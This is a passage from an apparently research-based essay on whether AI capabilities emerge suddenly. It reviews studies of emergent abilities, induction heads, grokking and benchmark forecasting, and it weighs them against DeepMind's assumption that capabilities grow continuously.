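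The two groups also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test found a less than one in a thousand chance that a single-peaked distribution would look so divided. The pretraining loss of the same runs had one smooth peak, so a developer could not have told from that loss alone which runs had learned to take the exam.

This is good evidence that a large difference in ability can fail to show up in an ordinary loss curve, but the ability was mostly answering in the right format. When a model learns the format, its scores in law, history and mathematics all rise at once from zero to at least the guessing rate, even if it has learned nothing about those subjects. Replacing two layers is also a much smaller change than restarting from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

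A grammar experiment avoids that second problem because the team trained its models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setup. The models learned to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only when the first auxiliary isn't the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Models with three layers scored around 70 percent on such sentences. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and always applied it.

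### Abilities that arrive within one run

Developers have seen abilities jump during training since the first GPT. Boaz Barak recounts in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that in 2018 the model's developers noticed its skill at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative rise sharply partway through training.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, the open model family Michaud and colleagues also used. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints from each run. In one task, the prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present once the correct number became the model's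 most likely next token.

Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and those that did learned it at widely different points in training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Since this is a continuous measure, strict scoring did not create the jump. But most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a gradual change over a few hundred steps would look equally sudden.

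At the same point in training, several attention heads changed their attention patterns. One began to attend to the previous token, and another to the answer's position in the first string. To test whether these changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and forced some of its heads to use the next checkpoint's attention patterns, leaving all other parameters unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The method also worked on three other tasks: repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

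The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed and lacked the right attention patterns. This resembles, on a very small scale, the overhang that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. I would be cautious about the comparison, because copying consists almost entirely of attending to the right place, so supplying the attention pattern nearly supplies the answer. It might help much less on a task that requires a long calculation after the model has found the relevant information.

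Even within the copying task, different prompts became solvable at different training steps. Yet in the largest model, the heads that mattered most for one prompt overlapped with those for another about five times as much as chance would predict. A shared mechanism is therefore not enough to guarantee simultaneous jumps in performance.

Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which they knew the right pattern. One used rows of colored cells, where each cell's next color depends on its neighbors. The models learned smoothly on short rows but stalled for longer as the rows grew. With 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was as simple as before. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the right cells, learning began after about 100 steps. A long flat stretch may therefore mean that the model has not yet found the relevant information,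 and a small hint can be enough to start learning.

### Induction heads and a visible bump in the loss

Induction heads are the closest laboratory example of one mechanism improving many kinds of prediction at once. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it, and the second uses those records to find what followed the current token last time.

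Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They also measured how much each model gained from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. This gain was under 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, a period of about 2,500 steps, and then stopped rising. Induction heads formed during the same period.

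The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall training loss, the only place where the fall in loss sped up. Loss on later tokens had improved by about 0.25 nats relative to early tokens, several times the 0.04 nats that would stand out on a scaling curve. For large models, the change took up only 1 or 2 percent of training.

The models became worse at some predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs". A circuit that copies earlier text would be expected to have this effect, which helps to identify the cause.

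The evidence from small models is stronger. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all the gain from context disappeared. They also changed the design so that a single layer could perform the circuit's function. One-layer models, which normally gain little from context, then went through the transition, and models with more layers went through it earlier. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happen at the same time. The team trained each model once and saved the large models only each time the number of steps doubled, so the width of the window is much less certain for the large models.

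In a 13-billion-parameter model, heads that met the definition of an induction head also helped translate between English, French and German, and label lines of text by an abstract pattern. One mechanism can therefore serve quite different tasks. But in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point to later work in which a different set of heads was responsible for learning tasks from solved examples. Induction heads improve the prediction of later tokens in general, but they may explain less of the few-shot ability that made GPT-3 famous.

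The transition also did not give large models a greater gain from context, which ended at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. On a plot of final loss against model size, the only visible trace of the transition may be the lump that Kaplan and colleagues saw between one-layer and two-layer models. A scaling curve may not show a sudden change during training if every model on it has already gone through that change.

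Aoyama and colleagues showed that people can predict the timing. They trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of texts per training step) and context sizes (C, the length of each text in tokens), and fitted the number of steps before induction heads form:

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 and about 780 steps for batches of 512. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The timing barely varied in six setups repeated with three seeds. So some abrupt changes depend less on chance than those in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment.

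The formula may not carry over to other training methods. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, it predicts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but they observed it at 1 to 3 billion. Those models were trained on longer texts than any used to fit the formula. Researchers could fit the formula because they already knew which circuit to look for and could watch it form many times, which is not possible for a transition that has not happened yet.

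### Progress that test scores don't show

An ability can also appear long after a model seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of a table of modular division, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. The model got almost all of the training half right in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of getting the other half right until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to master it. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

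Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers a and b modulo 113, and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer. For wrong answers the five waves are out of step and partly cancel out.

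Knowing this, they could measure at any point in training how well the network would do with only those five waves, and how badly it would do on its training examples without them. They used these measures to divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Epochs | Change inside the network | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorized the training examples | High |
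| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit for adding angles formed | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded | Fell suddenly |

The general method therefore developed for about 8,000 epochs before it appeared in the test results. Barak's parity experiment showed a similar pattern.

These measures could not have given early warning on an unfamiliar task, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five waves by examining the finished network. They also acknowledge having no general way to predict when the jump will come. Grokking itself depends on the setup. Their networks grokked only with some pressure toward small parameters or a similar constraint, and with enough training data the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, which is far from the setting in which grokking is most dramatic.

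The order of events may be a more practical warning than a special measure. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), small models had to work out the meaning of abstract symbols from examples in the prompt. With every seed, they learned in the same order, starting with where punctuation goes, then which symbols could be answers, and later, more gradually, how to rule out wrong ones. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, models first predicted from how often each symbol had appeared, then switched rapidly to using pairs of symbols. The simpler method worked well enough to delay the switch. Where such a sequence is reliable, reaching one stage is a sign that the next may follow, though it doesn't show how soon.

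### From small experiments to large models

The largest models trained repeatedly from scratch in these experiments had a few hundred million parameters, and most had far fewer. Baherwani and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Luck matters most for abilities near the limit of what a model can learn. Copying a string or counting past 30 is trivial for a current model, so a frontier model would show no variation between training runs on these tasks. It might still vary a lot on harder ones, but nobody is likely to pay to train such a model 200 times to find out.

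If luck matters at the frontier, a developer can be wrong about what its next model will be able to do even after testing a similar one. Suppose each model trained at some scale has a 10 percent chance of acquiring a dangerous ability. A developer that trains and tests one model will probably not find the ability. But if ten developers each train one, and their luck is independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the models has it.

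Most of these jumps also happened over the course of training, while the debate over emergence is mainly about model size. Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest how a jump during training can produce a jump across model sizes. Suppose that a small model typically learns a task after 200,000 steps and a larger one after 100,000. If every run stops at step 143,000, as Pythia's did, only the larger model will have the ability, and a plot against size will show a jump. Longer training would move the jump to a smaller size, so the size at which an ability appears depends partly on when the developers stopped training.

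Ordinary language models show some of the same behavior. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss into parts according to the directions in which training moves the parameters. The parts show sudden changes for some grammatical constructions, even though the ordinary loss curves for those constructions look smooth. This supports the view that many small jumps lie beneath an average curve. However, these jumps are in grammar, and they happen at different times.

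### Whether unrelated domains jump together

None of these experiments shows a simultaneous jump in unrelated domains. Most could not have shown one, because the researchers trained each network on a single task or tested only a few closely related ones. The absence of such a jump is therefore very weak evidence against a generality threshold.

In the most direct test, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) followed OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, lightly trained each one to follow instructions, and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They also recorded when the model's loss on samples of its pretraining text became low and stable, which they treat as memorization. Test scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized enough text. The delay differed between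 domains, with mathematics and code needing much more memorized text than the other two. Li and colleagues conclude that the model did not suddenly improve on most test questions at the same time.

Part of their evidence for smaller leaps is weaker than it looks, because they grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly. Any group chosen this way must show a rise at about that checkpoint, however the model learns. The comparison between whole domains doesn't depend on this grouping, and it is the evidence relevant to a threshold. Ten checkpoints are too few to give exact timing, but a large leap in all four domains at once would have been hard to miss. The experiment covers only one model, which is not very capable by current standards, so the result is evidence against a threshold within that model's range of ability but little evidence about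 whether one exists above it.

Two other cases come closer to a shared jump. Nanda and colleagues mention research in which AlphaZero, Soares's example of a steep learning curve, quickly learned many human chess concepts between its 10,000th and 30,000th training steps, though those concepts all belong to one game. Induction heads help with more varied tasks, including repeating names, translation and matching abstract patterns. They show that a single circuit can improve predictions across much of a model's text within a small part of training. But the models improved at using context and remained poor at most of the tasks people now use language models for.

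The Pythia checkpoints would allow a better test with little effort. Researchers could choose several tasks that don't obviously rely on the same mechanisms and check whether the seeds that learn one task early also learn the others early. If they do, something shared controls the timing and would be worth identifying. If the times are unrelated, luck will average out across tasks, as in the earlier example, and a jump in a broad score would be much harder to attribute to chance.

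## Forecasts of single-task and broad scores from smaller models

A forecast can test for a threshold even when nobody knows what would cause one. Researchers fit a curve to the scores of small models, extend it to the size of a larger model, and compare the prediction with the larger model's actual score. If the score jumps as predicted, developers could have prepared for it, and the jump isn't the kind of surprise that would support the threshold claim. If the score is far above the prediction, there may have been a threshold between the small models and the larger one, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong curve.

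A successful forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute is stronger evidence against a threshold than one across a twofold gap, because a threshold is more likely to fall inside the wider gap. However, a jump smaller than the forecast's error would go unnoticed. It is also much easier to extend a curve that is already rising than to predict when a flat one will start to rise.

### GPT-4

The forecasts with the widest gaps are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data. It used a power law with a loss floor, fitted to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For that it fitted

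−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. As with GPT-3's addition scores, pass rates that follow a simple curve like this can stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then seem to jump.

OpenAI calls both predictions accurate but shows them only as plots, without error figures. For the coding forecast, it left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published the plot for the third-easiest group. The other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only on problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't be used on problems that small models never solve, which is where a threshold might appear.

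OpenAI also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance is hard to predict. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who extended the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline. But this is only one task, and it came from a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse, so reversals are probably more common there than among ordinary tasks.

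### Measuring very low success rates

Researchers can measure small models' progress even if they succeed only once in ten thousand attempts, by letting them try often enough. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models answer a question repeatedly until one or two answers were correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They trained two series of models on different mixtures of text and code, and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

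The four main forecasts by Hu and colleagues were off by 0.05 percent of the true value on HumanEval in one series, 2.9 percent on HumanEval in the other, 1.7 percent on a task about dates and 19 percent on guessing films from emoji. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, and success rates were still very low, at 6 percent or less on HumanEval and about 0.3 percent on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues therefore showed that the seemingly flat part of such a curve is rising and that they could follow it a little further, but they did not predict a jump that then happened.

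Hu and colleagues also found a pattern that they call accelerated emergence and say remains hard to predict. If a success rate P follows the usual scaling law, a plot of ln(−ln P) against the logarithm of model size is a straight line. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up odd patterns from examples in the prompt, the line bent because performance improved faster with model size than the law predicts. The other three tasks were too hard for the smallest models to give enough data points. Hu and colleagues also prove that the need to get several steps right cannot cause accelerated emergence. If success at each step follows the scaling law, success at the whole task improves more and more slowly by this measure, because the hardest step increasingly limits the result.

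Their tentative explanation is that a model contains more than one mechanism for a task and that a better one takes over as models grow. An invented example shows why this would make a forecast fail. Suppose the first mechanism has a success rate of exp(−7 × N^(−0.1)) and the second exp(−200 × N^(−0.8)), where N is model size relative to the smallest model, and the model always does as well as the better of the two.

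| Relative size | First mechanism | Second mechanism | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | about 0 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.4% | about 0 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 45% | 45% |

A curve fitted to the first three models matches them perfectly and predicts a 3 percent success rate for the fourth. Measuring the success rate more precisely would not improve the prediction. Hu and colleagues tested the idea only by showing that a two-mechanism curve fits their data better than a straight line, but a formula with more free parameters usually fits better. Still, this is the clearest account in the forecasting literature of how smooth results from smaller models could be followed by an unexpected result from a larger one.

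### Bringing a jump forward by fine-tuning

Sometimes small models do no better than guessing, even over many attempts. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes forecasts from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models also stay near chance up to a point and then improve, but they reach that point earlier in pretraining, and more examples move it earlier still. The researchers fine-tuned models on smaller and smaller sets of examples, tracked how the point moved, and estimated where it would be for a model given only a few examples in its prompt.

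They describe a score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some value E, after which it rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

With D fine-tuning examples, the turning point is

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

They fitted this to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The tasks were MMLU, the GSM8K math problems, the CommonsenseQA test of everyday knowledge, and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early they could predict it. The turning point came at 4.3 times the compute of the last checkpoint they needed on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

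This forecasts a jump using models that show no sign of the ability, which OpenAI and Hu and colleagues did not attempt. But the allowed error of 0.1 nats is generous. Lowering a loss from 2 to 1.9 nats takes nearly three times the compute under Kaplan's compute law and about ten times under Hoffmann's. A forecast could therefore be off by as much compute as it looked ahead and still count as a success, although many of the actual errors were much smaller. On GSM8K, one failed prediction fell between two successful ones.

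Snell and colleagues then tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models could solve almost none of its problems, and even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16 percent. They forecast that a model of the same kind would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger such model to check this against.

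They acknowledge that their forecasts extend only about four times ahead in scale, far short of OpenAI's thousand, and that the method may work less well when a task combines many skills, as the work of AI agents does. The method also requires a training set, often of at least a few hundred examples, so someone must already have thought of the ability and collected problems that test it. That is reasonable for a known danger such as writing malicious code, but a generality threshold would bring competence in domains for which nobody had prepared examples.

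### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A benchmark's overall score can stay flat while performance on its easy and hard questions changes. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions by how hard the smaller models found them. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and better at the easy ones, then better at the hard questions and worse at the easy ones. These changes roughly canceled out, so the overall score barely moved. It began to rise sharply at about the size where performance on the easy questions started improving again. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed similar patterns, some more clearly than others.

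One of the hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to favor an answer that would be right if the question had said "does". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation scores worse than random guessing.

Wu and Lo turned this into a forecast by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the jump, then extending both curves to larger models and averaging them. On MMLU their forecast predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score missed it. They also tested the method on arithmetic and on questions in Persian. Their evidence is weaker than that of Snell and colleagues, because Wu and Lo located the jump by eye after seeing all the results and chose the shapes of the curves to match the patterns in those results. They present the comparisons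 mainly as plots, so it's hard to say how large the errors were.

A more general obstacle comes from how researchers calculate multiple-choice scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. It starts with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer among all possible continuations of the text. It then compares that with the probabilities of the few wrong answers on offer, and finally gives credit only if the correct answer has the highest probability.

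Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2 percent to the correct answer and 1 percent to the most likely wrong answer, and a larger model assigns 20 and 30 percent to the same two answers. The probability of the correct answer has risen tenfold, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, separately for each question. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

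On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely models' results on each question correlated with training compute. With the raw log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they compared the correct answer with the wrong ones, the correlation was that high for only about 40 percent, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which the mirage paper had used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps, did not restore the correlations. The study measured correlations, not forecasts, and its models had at most 13 billion parameters. But it means that an unpredicted change on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, because changes in the probabilities of the wrong answers alone could have caused it.

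### Averages over many tasks

A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on one task because the errors on different tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks are each off by about 8 percentage points, independently of one another, the forecast for their average will be off by only about 2. A jump of 10 points on every task would raise the average by 10 points, well above that error. A jump of 50 points on a single task would raise it by only about 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from forecast error.

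*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews studies that forecast benchmark scores from smaller models. Owen (2024) predicted total scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold gap in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models with a twentieth of the compute. Gadre's result would rule out even a modest jump shared across tasks over that twentyfold gap, but Owen's errors are too large to rule out such a jump over the tenfold gap.

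| Forecast | Gap in compute | Error | Could the smaller models already do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times | No figure given | Not applicable |
| GPT-4's coding (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | No figure given | Yes, occasionally |
| Four success rates (Hu and colleagues) | About 2.6 times | 0.05 to 19 percent of the true value | Yes, very rarely |
| Point where scores start to rise (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Under 0.1 nats | No |
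| BIG-Bench and MMLU totals (Owen) | 10 times | Up to 20 percentage points | Some of the tasks |
| Average of 17 tasks (Gadre) | 20 times | Within 1 percentage point | Some of the tasks |

The forecasts that span a wide gap in compute are all of quantities that were already improving in the small models. For abilities that the small models lacked, the longest forecast spans about a fourfold increase in compute, which is roughly how much the largest training runs have grown each year.

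Ruan and colleagues (2024) looked for what different benchmarks have in common. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks. Principal component analysis searches for the weighted sum of the columns

w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈ × score₈

on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the differences that remain, and so on. With school exam results, the first component would probably reflect how good a student is overall, and the second might separate students who are better at mathematics from those who are better at languages.

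Three components explained the eight benchmarks well, and the first rose smoothly with compute over five orders of magnitude and across many model families. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that something like general competence scales smoothly. The smooth rise is good evidence because a jump shared across benchmarks should show most in the first component. If all eight weights are equal, a 20-point jump on every benchmark moves the component eight times as far as a 20-point jump on one. However, model families differ in their data and training methods, which scatters the points and could hide a moderate jump.

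Shah and colleagues also report that Ruan's team could predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Wu and Lo object that such forecasts, including Ruan's, Owen's and Gadre's, are usually fitted to data that include some models past the jump. If so, the forecasts show that the curve is smooth, which matters for the threshold question, but not that anyone would have predicted the jump beforehand.

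### Newer models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* extends the record to March 2026. It adds the Proteus-2k dataset, which covers about 2,400 newly tested open models, to some 5,000 results from a public leaderboard. As in Ruan's study, three components explain nearly all the variation (about 95 percent here), but only the first clearly rises with pretraining compute. If compute drove several separate kinds of ability, more than one component should rise with it.

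The study tested its S-shaped curves for the best reachable scores by using one period's releases to draw a curve that 98 percent of models should fall below, then checking it against the next period's releases. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of that target. A jump in ability at some level of compute would have put many new models above the curve. The best scores among the Proteus-2k models also mostly stayed below it, and the main exceptions were in mathematics.

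This test is easier to pass than it sounds. A flat line that ignored compute missed by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The comparison also covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it shows that the relationship was stable over time but doesn't test whether it holds at larger scales.

A forecast of small models' math scores from size alone would have been badly wrong. The study estimates that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on a set of hard math problems rose from 3 percent at the start of the record to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. The models were no larger, so the gains must have come from better methods or more training data. The difference between the two gains counts against a jump in general ability.

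Other recent results are mixed. Krajewski and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy follows simple power laws in compute if the training setup is tightly controlled, while several other groups found task scores much noisier than loss. Xu and colleagues (2025) group tasks to isolate the predictable ones. This is useful for planning a training run but a poor test for thresholds, because it excludes the tasks most likely to behave unexpectedly.

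### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. If this holds, developers can test safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few steps in scale. Otherwise, they would need defenses against systems of almost any ability, which Shah and colleagues consider economically infeasible. Victoria Krakovna, one of the contributors, had earlier worked with other colleagues to separate the claims that make up the sharp left turn.

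Some surprises are tolerable, provided that jumps in ability are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Jumps are too frequent if developers can't deal with them all. An isolated jump is less dangerous than a general one because the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can accomplish. A generality threshold would by definition produce a jump that is too general, and probably one that is too large.

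Their argument begins with history. Katja Grace, who had discussed takeoff speed with Soares, led a search for cases of extremely rapid progress in technologies that people were trying to improve (Grace and colleagues, 2021). The search found several events in which at least one measure advanced by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because the search was so extensive, Grace concluded that the base rate for such a jump in AI is relatively low. Shah and colleagues don't give a number.

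They also offer a reason why such jumps should be rare. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into parts. If every part is necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many separate advances, so it varies less. This argument is persuasive for a field that improves by many small contributions, but less so if one missing part is holding back all the others, because solving it would release the rest at once. Krakovna and colleagues had described this situation as an overhang. The historical rate also depends on what AI is compared with, and it will not be very informative to someone who thinks general intelligence is unlike ships or telescopes.

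Their second claim, citing Owen, Gadre and Ruan, is that general capabilities have not shown large, sudden jumps so far. The third is that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and that the way researchers measure performance may explain many of them. In most reported cases of emergence, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90 percent, including GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Both involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute, which developers rarely make in one step.

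Finally, they claim that no specific argument for a future jump seems likely to be right. The argument they find most convincing is that reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock many abilities together, much as writing out intermediate steps helps only models above a certain size. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds, yet rarely progress suddenly. They add that scores from step-by-step reasoning rise smoothly with scale, and that the apparent threshold is the size at which this method overtakes the ordinary one.

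Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often find a smooth metric only after a jump has happened, so they may have picked it with hindsight, and that people usually care about the metric that jumped. They add that most studies vary model size while keeping the prompts and surrounding software the same, so a better way of using models could produce a larger jump than these studies suggest. If someone outside the laboratory discovered such a method, every user of a released model could gain new abilities that nobody had tested for safety. A radically different training method could also follow its own scaling law and start well above the current one.

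DeepMind's definition of continuity counts research effort as an input, so progress could become extremely fast and still be continuous if AI systems begin to do most AI research. Shah and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible. Their continuity assumption therefore rules out much less of what Soares and Yudkowsky fear than its name suggests.

### Where an average would miss a jump

Even a perfect forecast of an average score covers only the tasks in that average. The benchmarks behind these results are mostly exams, puzzles, short programming tasks and other questions with known answers. A model that suddenly became able to manage a long project or run a laboratory might score only slightly higher on them. Saturation also makes jumps look smaller. If half the benchmarks in an average are already near full marks, a jump that would otherwise have added 20 points to each benchmark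 raises the average by only about 10.

The range of scale is just as limited. Shah and colleagues cite Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who find that a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute will probably be technically feasible by 2030. No one in this literature has forecast a broad average across more than a 20-fold gap in compute. Three such forecasts in a row would reach only 8,000 times, and the second and third would have to start from models that don't exist when the first is made. Ruan's data span five orders of magnitude, but they describe models that researchers had already tested. Yudkowsky has also suggested that the decisive technology might begin with no big jump on existing tasks, in which case a smooth average would surprise neither side.

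Forecasts could test for a shared threshold more directly than averages do. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become common. If a developer did so for 40 unrelated tasks, using methods equally likely to produce forecasts that are too low or too high, about 20 predictions should turn out too low. If the errors were independent, 30 or more would be too low only about once in 900 times. A threshold could cause that pattern, but so could a better training recipe, so the developer would have to train the small models the same way as the large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It would also need to include tasks the small models cannot do at all, because a threshold would make the most difference on those.

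## Broad ability scores of frontier models over time

Forecasters need to know how much compute went into each model to compare small and large ones, but the leading laboratories now rarely publish that, so researchers mostly plot the broad scores of the most capable models against release date. In several of these plots, scores have risen faster since 2024. Faster growth alone is ambiguous evidence of a generality threshold, and part of it can come from how researchers construct the score.

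### How many benchmarks become one number

The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and a typical model has results on only a minority of them. To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

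C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch fits all these values together to match the known results as closely as possible. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 150 points isn't 15 percent better than one with 130.

The S-shaped curve σ determines how far apart the models are. With α = 1, a model that improves from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark gains one unit of ability, and so does a model that improves from 88 to 95 percent. The data don't require this spacing, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, because other curves can fit benchmark results about as well and would space the models differently. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of which of two models is better than of how much better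 it is, and any claim that progress has sped up depends on the size of those differences.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar ability score to estimate how fast AI prices have fallen for a given quality. Removing the benchmarks whose answers models might have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

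The newest models are the hardest to place because they get nearly full marks on many tests. In a simplified version of the ECI in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on a very hard mathematics benchmark puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95 percent puts it at 176 ± 4. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so the analyst has to replace it with a lower one. With α = 1, replacing it with 99 percent puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and replacing it with 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch recently changed its statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version is sensitive to the choice of replacement.

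METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, uses almost the same formula, with task length as the measure of difficulty. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, then

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

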